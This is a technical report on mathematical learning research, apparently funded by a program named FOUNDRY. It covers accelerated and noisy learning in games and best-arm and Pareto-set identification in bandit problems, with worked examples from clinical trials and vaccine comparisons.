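The results on pure strategies require noise that affects every score, and the rule for spans excludes one common penalty, the logarithmic barrier. The outcome also depends on how the noise enters. In an older model where players imitate one another, strong enough noise makes every pure strategy stable, even a bad one. Cauvin and colleagues simulated learning in four small games but did not test trained models. They prove their results for continuous time and leave learning in separate rounds to future work. They expect the drift away from mixed equilibria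 to stop if players give less and less weight to new observations.

### Learning faster with momentum

Standard FTRL approaches a strict equilibrium at a geometric rate, which means that the error shrinks by about the same factor each round. Lotidis, Giannou and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerated Regularized Learning in Finite N-Person Games*, made it faster by borrowing an idea from Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a classic algorithm from 1983 that builds up momentum as it moves downhill. They called the result "follow the accelerated leader", or FTXL, and acknowledge FOUNDRY's grant among others. Each round, every player updates a momentum p and then the scores y:

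p_{n+1} = p_n + γ v_n

y_{n+1} = y_n + γ p_{n+1}

Here v_n is the latest information about payoffs and γ is the step size. The player turns scores into a strategy as in FTRL.

Suppose one action earns 1 more than another in every round, and γ is 0.1. After 100 rounds of FTRL, the better action's score is 10 higher, and a player using the entropy penalty picks the worse action with probability 0.00005. With FTXL, the score gap is 50.5 and the probability is about 10⁻²². FTXL is slower at first because momentum takes time to build, and it overtakes FTRL only after 19 rounds. In general, FTXL's error after T rounds shrinks like exp(−cT²) for some constant c, while FTRL's shrinks like exp(−cT).

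Lotidis and colleagues proved this rate for three kinds of feedback. Players may know the average payoff of each action against the others' mixed strategies, or they may learn after each round what every action would have earned. With bandit feedback, they see only what their chosen action earned, so they have to try other actions now and then. The correction terms are larger when players have less information, but the T² remains. Nesterov's method also includes friction, which slows the movement. In these games, friction only made convergence slower, so the researchers removed it.

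The guarantee applies only when players start near a strict equilibrium, and with the two noisier kinds of feedback it holds only with high probability. It does not cover Matching Pennies, which has no strict equilibrium, and it does not show which equilibrium players will reach if they start farther away. If the best alternative action is nearly as good as the equilibrium action, convergence is slower and players have to start closer to the equilibrium.

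In simulations, FTXL converged faster than the entropy version of FTRL in a small zero-sum game and in a traffic game with 100 drivers. The drivers chose between a road with a fixed delay of 1.1 and one whose delay equaled the share of drivers using it. Everyone taking the second road is a strict equilibrium, because the delay there is then 1 and a driver who switched would face 1.1. Both methods did worse with bandit feedback.

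### Equilibria that survive small changes

In a continuous game, players choose from a continuous range of options, as a bakery does when it sets a price or divides up its flour. In *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked which equilibria remain equilibria despite small errors in the description of the game, and whether noisy learners reach the same ones. Mertikopoulos's co-authorship alone does not make the paper a FOUNDRY output.

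They considered local equilibria, where no player gains by a small deviation. Such an equilibrium is *strategically robust* if it remains an equilibrium in every game whose payoff slopes differ by less than some fixed amount. They measured changes in slopes because no equilibrium survives every small change in the payoffs themselves. Even a tiny ripple in a player's profits can be steep enough to make a neighbouring choice better.

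Suppose a bakery puts a share x of its flour into bread, and its profit rises by 1 for each unit of x. Its best choice is x = 1, and this stays the best choice as long as the slope changes by less than 1. If profit is instead −(x − 0.5)², the best choice is 0.5, and an extra slope of 0.01 moves it to 0.505. Lotidis and colleagues proved that robust equilibria are corners of the set of possible choices, and that payoffs fall at a definite rate in every direction away from them.

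These corners also attract noisy learners. If FTRL starts near a robust equilibrium with a small enough constant step size, it converges there with high probability, whatever the regulariser. This holds even if players see only their own payoffs, as long as they estimate the slopes by trying nearby choices. FTRL's memory is important here. Suppose the bakery's true slope is 1 but its noisy reading is 3 or −1 with equal probability. A method that moves x by only the latest reading steps back from 1 whenever the reading is −1. FTRL adds up all the readings, and their total grows until single errors no longer matter.

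FTRL cannot converge to an equilibrium in the interior, where every player could move in any direction, if the noise persists. The remaining equilibria lie on the boundary but are not robust, and whether FTRL converges to them can depend on the regulariser. In a one-player example with payoff −(3/4)x^(4/3) for x between 0 and 1, the best choice is 0, where the slope of the payoff is zero. Under the same noise, FTRL converges to 0 with probability 1 if the regulariser is −2√x, and with probability 0 if it is x log x.

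Robustness is therefore sufficient for convergence near an equilibrium, but not always necessary. The example shows only that a guarantee that holds for every regulariser cannot cover all boundary equilibria. Several well-known classes of games, including some models of traffic and of competition between firms, almost always have a robust equilibrium. But a game whose only equilibria are in the interior has no robust equilibrium, and noisy FTRL with a constant step size cannot settle at an equilibrium in such a game.

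## How many observations does a reliable decision need?

Every patient in a clinical trial adds time and expense, so doctors comparing several drugs want to stop as soon as it is clear which one works best. If they stop too early, a few lucky recoveries can make the wrong drug look best.

Statisticians treat such a trial as a bandit problem. The full name, *multi-armed bandit*, comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each drug is an arm, and the reward might be how much the patient who receives it improves. The model was first developed in the 1930s for clinical trials.

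Many bandit methods try to collect as much reward as possible while they learn. In *best-arm identification*, the learner only has to name the arm with the highest average reward, and low rewards during learning don't count against it. In the *fixed-confidence* version, the user chooses a number δ, such as 0.05, and the learner must keep the probability of a wrong answer below δ whatever the true averages are. It should also stop as early as it can. Its sample complexity is the average number of observations it needs.

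### The fewest observations possible

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, proved a lower limit on this number that no method can beat. They now lead FOUNDRY's teams in Lyon and Lille, but other grants paid for this paper, which is the foundation for much of the later funded work. The limit is

average number of observations ≥ T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ)

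where kl(δ, 1 − δ) equals (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ), with natural logarithms. This factor depends only on how sure the user wants to be, and T* measures how hard the problem is:

1/T* = max over w of [ min over λ of Σ w_a d(μ_a, λ_a) ]

Here μ_a is the true average of arm a, and w_a is the share of observations that go to it. The minimum is over all alternatives λ, which are sets of averages with a different best arm. The function d measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, for μ_a over λ_a. A good plan therefore sets the shares to make the most confusing alternative as easy as possible to rule out.

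Suppose two drugs have Gaussian results with variance 1 and averages that differ by 0.5. Then d is (μ_a − λ_a)²/2. The most confusing alternative moves both averages to the midpoint, a change of 0.25 each, so each observation gives 0.25²/2 = 1/32 of a unit of evidence. T* is therefore 32, which is 8 divided by the square of the gap. With δ = 0.05, the other factor is 2.65, so the limit is 32 × 2.65, or about 85 patients.

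If the gap is 0.25, the limit rises to about 339. At the original gap, reducing δ from 5% to 1% raises the limit only from 85 to 144. Small differences between drugs therefore take many observations to detect, while extra certainty requires fairly few more.

The limit applies to doctors who do not know the gap. If they knew that one drug was better by exactly 0.5, they would need only 44 patients, because they would not have to consider smaller gaps. They could give each drug to 22 patients and choose the one with the higher average, with an error probability just under 5%.

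### Track-and-Stop

The best shares w depend on the true averages, which the learner does not know. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, estimates them as it goes:

1. It calculates which shares would be best if its current estimates were correct.
2. It picks the arm that is furthest behind its share. If any arm has had fewer than roughly √t of the t observations so far, that arm goes first, so that an unlucky start cannot rule out a good drug for ever.
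3. It calculates how much evidence it has against every alternative with a different best arm, and stops when the weakest of these totals passes a threshold.

For K arms with yes/no outcomes, such as cured or not cured, the threshold log(2t(K − 1)/δ) keeps the error probability below δ. As δ approaches zero, the ratio of the algorithm's average sample size to the lower limit approaches 1. For other families of distributions, the proof shows that this ratio can be made as close to 1 as desired.

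At ordinary values of δ, the algorithm can need considerably more observations than the limit. Garivier and Kaufmann simulated four arms with success rates of 50%, 45%, 43% and 40%, and set δ to 0.1, which gives a limit of about 1,740 observations. Over 3,000 runs, Track-and-Stop needed 4,052 on average, while two older methods needed 8,437 and 9,590. These runs used a lower threshold than the proofs allowed, though they found even this threshold too cautious in practice.

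Most of the improvement in this test came from the stopping rule. When the researchers gave a similar rule to a "racing" method, which samples all surviving arms equally often, it needed only 4,516 observations. In another test, the best arm had a success rate of 30% and four others had rates between 18% and 21%. Racing with that rule needed 3,078 observations and Track-and-Stop needed 1,406, so the choice of shares mattered much more there.

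### Cheap and accurate measurements

Track-and-Stop treats all observations as equally costly. But an engineer comparing designs may be able to choose between a quick, rough simulation and a slow, accurate one. Poiani, Degenne and colleagues studied this case with FOUNDRY's support in *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (2024). For each observation, the learner picks an arm and a level of accuracy. The learner is given each level's cost and the largest error that level can introduce into an arm's average. The aim is to find the arm that is best at the most accurate level, for the lowest total cost.

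Their lower limit on the cost is C* × log(1/(2.4δ)). The logarithm replaces kl(δ, 1 − δ) and is slightly smaller, and C* resembles T* but measures evidence per unit of money. For two Gaussian arms and one level of accuracy, the new limit is eight times the one in earlier work on this problem.

One of their test cases shows how rough, low-cost measurements can help. Rough readings cost 0.5 and their average can be off by up to 0.1, while accurate readings cost 5. Four arms have a true average of 0.5 and a rough average of 0.4. The best arm has a true average of 0.6 and a rough average of 0.5. A rough average of 0.4 means the true average is at most 0.5, which is enough to reject an arm when another has a true average of 0.6. The best arm's true average could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 given its rough average, so that arm needs accurate readings.

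The ideal plan spends about 62% of the budget on accurate readings of the best arm and just under 10% on rough readings of each of the other arms. If the readings are Gaussian with equal variance, this plan needs about 30% of the budget required by the best plan that uses only accurate readings.

Track-and-Stop would need to calculate the ideal plan at every step, and Poiani and colleagues found no efficient way to do that. At each step, their algorithm, MF-GRAD, makes the small change to its current plan that it calculates would add the most evidence per unit of cost. They proved that its average cost matches the lower limit as δ shrinks to zero. In 1,000 simulated runs of the five-arm case with δ = 0.01, it had a lower cost than both an earlier method for several levels of accuracy and a method that used only accurate readings.

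The conference version of the paper also included a proof that, in almost every problem, each arm has a single level of accuracy worth using. The researchers later noticed that the proof works only for two arms, and corrected the theorem. Whether the result holds for more than two arms is an open question.

### Results that arrive in batches

Track-and-Stop can change its plan after every observation. If a drug takes three months to show an effect, treating 85 patients one after another would take more than 21 years. Real trials treat many patients at once and can revise the plan only after a whole batch of results comes in.

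Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, asked how few batches are enough to keep the total number of patients close to the minimum. Nobody knows T* beforehand, so the first batch may include more patients than the problem requires, or too few to reach a decision. By constructing a series of increasingly hard problems, they proved that an efficient method needs a number of batches that grows almost as fast as the logarithm of T*/T_min, where T_min is the difficulty of the easiest problem on which the method has to be efficient.

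Their algorithm, Phased Explore then Track (PET), works in phases. It samples all arms equally, then calculates the difficulty of the hardest problem still consistent with the data. If that difficulty is above the phase's limit, PET doubles the limit and explores further. Otherwise it runs one more batch, dividing the observations among the arms in the best proportions for that hardest problem. This batch is large enough to reach a decision unless the estimates are unusually far off.

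For best-arm identification, the average number of batches is at most log₂(T*/T₀) plus a constant, where T* is the difficulty of the problem and T₀ is the user's starting guess at it. Halving the gap between two drugs quadruples the number of patients needed but adds only two batches to this bound. The bound on the number of patients is much looser. For very small δ, it allows up to about 32 times the minimum, partly because Tuynman and Degenne chose simple constants over tight ones. It also includes a term that grows with the number of arms, because PET explores poor arms as much as good ones.

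One experiment tested PET on ten Gaussian arms with δ = 0.05. The best arm had an average of 1, and the others were between 0.6 and 0.9. Over 1,000 runs, PET used about as many batches as Opt-BBAI, an earlier batch method, but needed fewer observations. A version of Track-and-Stop that updated its plan only occasionally also did well, but it has no proved guarantee, and its average sample size was high on a different problem, comparing arms with a fixed threshold. The papers on accuracy levels and batches both acknowledge FOUNDRY's grant and another from the same agency.

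### Several outcomes at once

Often no single arm is best. Suppose researchers score three vaccines on antibody and immune-cell responses. Vaccine A scores 8 and 4, B scores 5 and 6, and C scores 4 and 5. B beats C on both measures, so they can drop C, but choosing between A and B depends on which measure matters more. A and B form the *Pareto set*, the options that no other option beats. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

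Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model*, looked for this set when there are many arms, each described by a few known features. For vaccines, these might be the technology, dose and timing. They assumed that each average outcome is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights, so observing one vaccine also gives information about the others.

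Each arm has a gap that measures how hard it is to classify. C's gap is 1, because raising both of its scores by 1 would bring it level with B. Without features, the number of observations needed grows roughly with the sum of 1/gap² over all arms. With the researchers' algorithm, GEGE, the sum includes only the h smallest gaps, where h is the number of features. For 259 arms with equal gaps and four features, the sum would be about 65 times smaller.

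In each round, GEGE spreads its observations so that it estimates all remaining arms about equally well, then classifies those with large estimated gaps and stops sampling them. The order in which it removes arms matters more here than in a search for a single best arm. If GEGE set B aside too early, C could look like a member of the Pareto set, since A does not beat it. With probability at least 1 − δ, GEGE provably avoids this mistake and finds the right set within its limit on observations. A lower limit shows that, for some problems of every size, no method can improve on the sum over h gaps by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

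The researchers tested GEGE on 259 chip designs with four features, looking for the best combinations of energy use and running time. Across 500 runs with δ = 0.01, GEGE needed far fewer observations than two existing methods. When they fixed the number of observations instead, its error probability was up to 50 percentage points lower than with a method that ignored the features. That method also needs about 2,000 observations before it can run on this many designs. FOUNDRY partly funded the work.

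### Adding the user's preferences

The Pareto set can be too large to be useful. If a doctor would give up to one point of cell response for each extra point of antibodies, vaccine A beats B, because it gains three points of antibodies and loses two of cell response. It also beats C, so only A remains. Mathematicians describe such preferences with a *cone*, which here is the set of changes that the user counts as improvements. The ordinary Pareto rule uses a narrower cone, which contains only changes that make nothing worse.

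In 2024, Shukla and Basu derived a lower limit on the number of observations needed for any such cone, but the formula was too hard to compute for algorithms to use in practice. In *FraPPE* (2025), partly funded by FOUNDRY, Das, Shukla and Basu simplified the calculation by showing that it is enough to compare each arm in the preferred set with a small number of neighbours. For 20 arms and three outcomes, the main term in the computing time per step is 180, ignoring constants and the time to find the Pareto set. The corresponding figure for an earlier method, which handles only the ordinary Pareto rule, is about 4.3 million.

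Their algorithm, FraPPE, follows the same pattern as Track-and-Stop, and its average sample size matches the lower limit as δ shrinks to zero. They tried it on data from COV-BOOST, a British trial of Covid-19 boosters, with 20 vaccine options and three immune responses. With δ = 0.1, it needed an average of 3,523 observations over 100 runs. Papers on two rival methods had reported 20,456 and 17,909. Kaufmann co-wrote one of those papers and Garivier co-wrote the other, and both are researchers in FOUNDRY's own teams.

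The comparison is somewhat uneven because the figures for the competing methods come from separate experiments. FraPPE's runs also used a simpler stopping threshold than the one in its proof of correctness, which may have let it stop sooner. Das and colleagues assume that the user can state the cone exactly, and leave the problem of learning it from the user's choices to future work.

### What if the rewards don't fit the model?

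Garivier and Kaufmann's theory assumes that rewards are independent and come from a known family of distributions with only the average unknown, such as Gaussians of known variance. Real patients' outcomes may not fit any such family. The later papers relax the requirement of a known family to different degrees. Tuynman and Degenne need only a known limit on how often extreme rewards occur, which covers any outcome on a bounded scale. Kone and colleagues allow similarly general noise, but their features must predict the averages exactly. FraPPE still requires a known family, though a broad one.

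GEGE and FraPPE also allow the outcomes of one observation to be related, as when patients with many antibodies tend to have a strong cell response too. But all four funded papers assume that each arm's averages stay fixed during the trial. If a new variant of a virus appeared halfway through, early and late patients given the same vaccine would no longer have the same expected outcomes, and the papers' error guarantees would no longer apply.

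Some newer work with FOUNDRY funding deals with changing conditions. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) studies arms whose rewards depend on a hidden state that changes over time. In reinforcement learning, the learner's own actions also affect what happens next. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026), which acknowledges the Lille team, studies a method for this setting. The learner repeatedly draws a model of its environment that is plausible given what it has seen so far, and acts as if that model were true. The aim is to lose as little reward as possible while learning, rather than to name the best option at the end. As with T*, the guarantee should depend on the difficulty of the particular problem rather than on the worst case.
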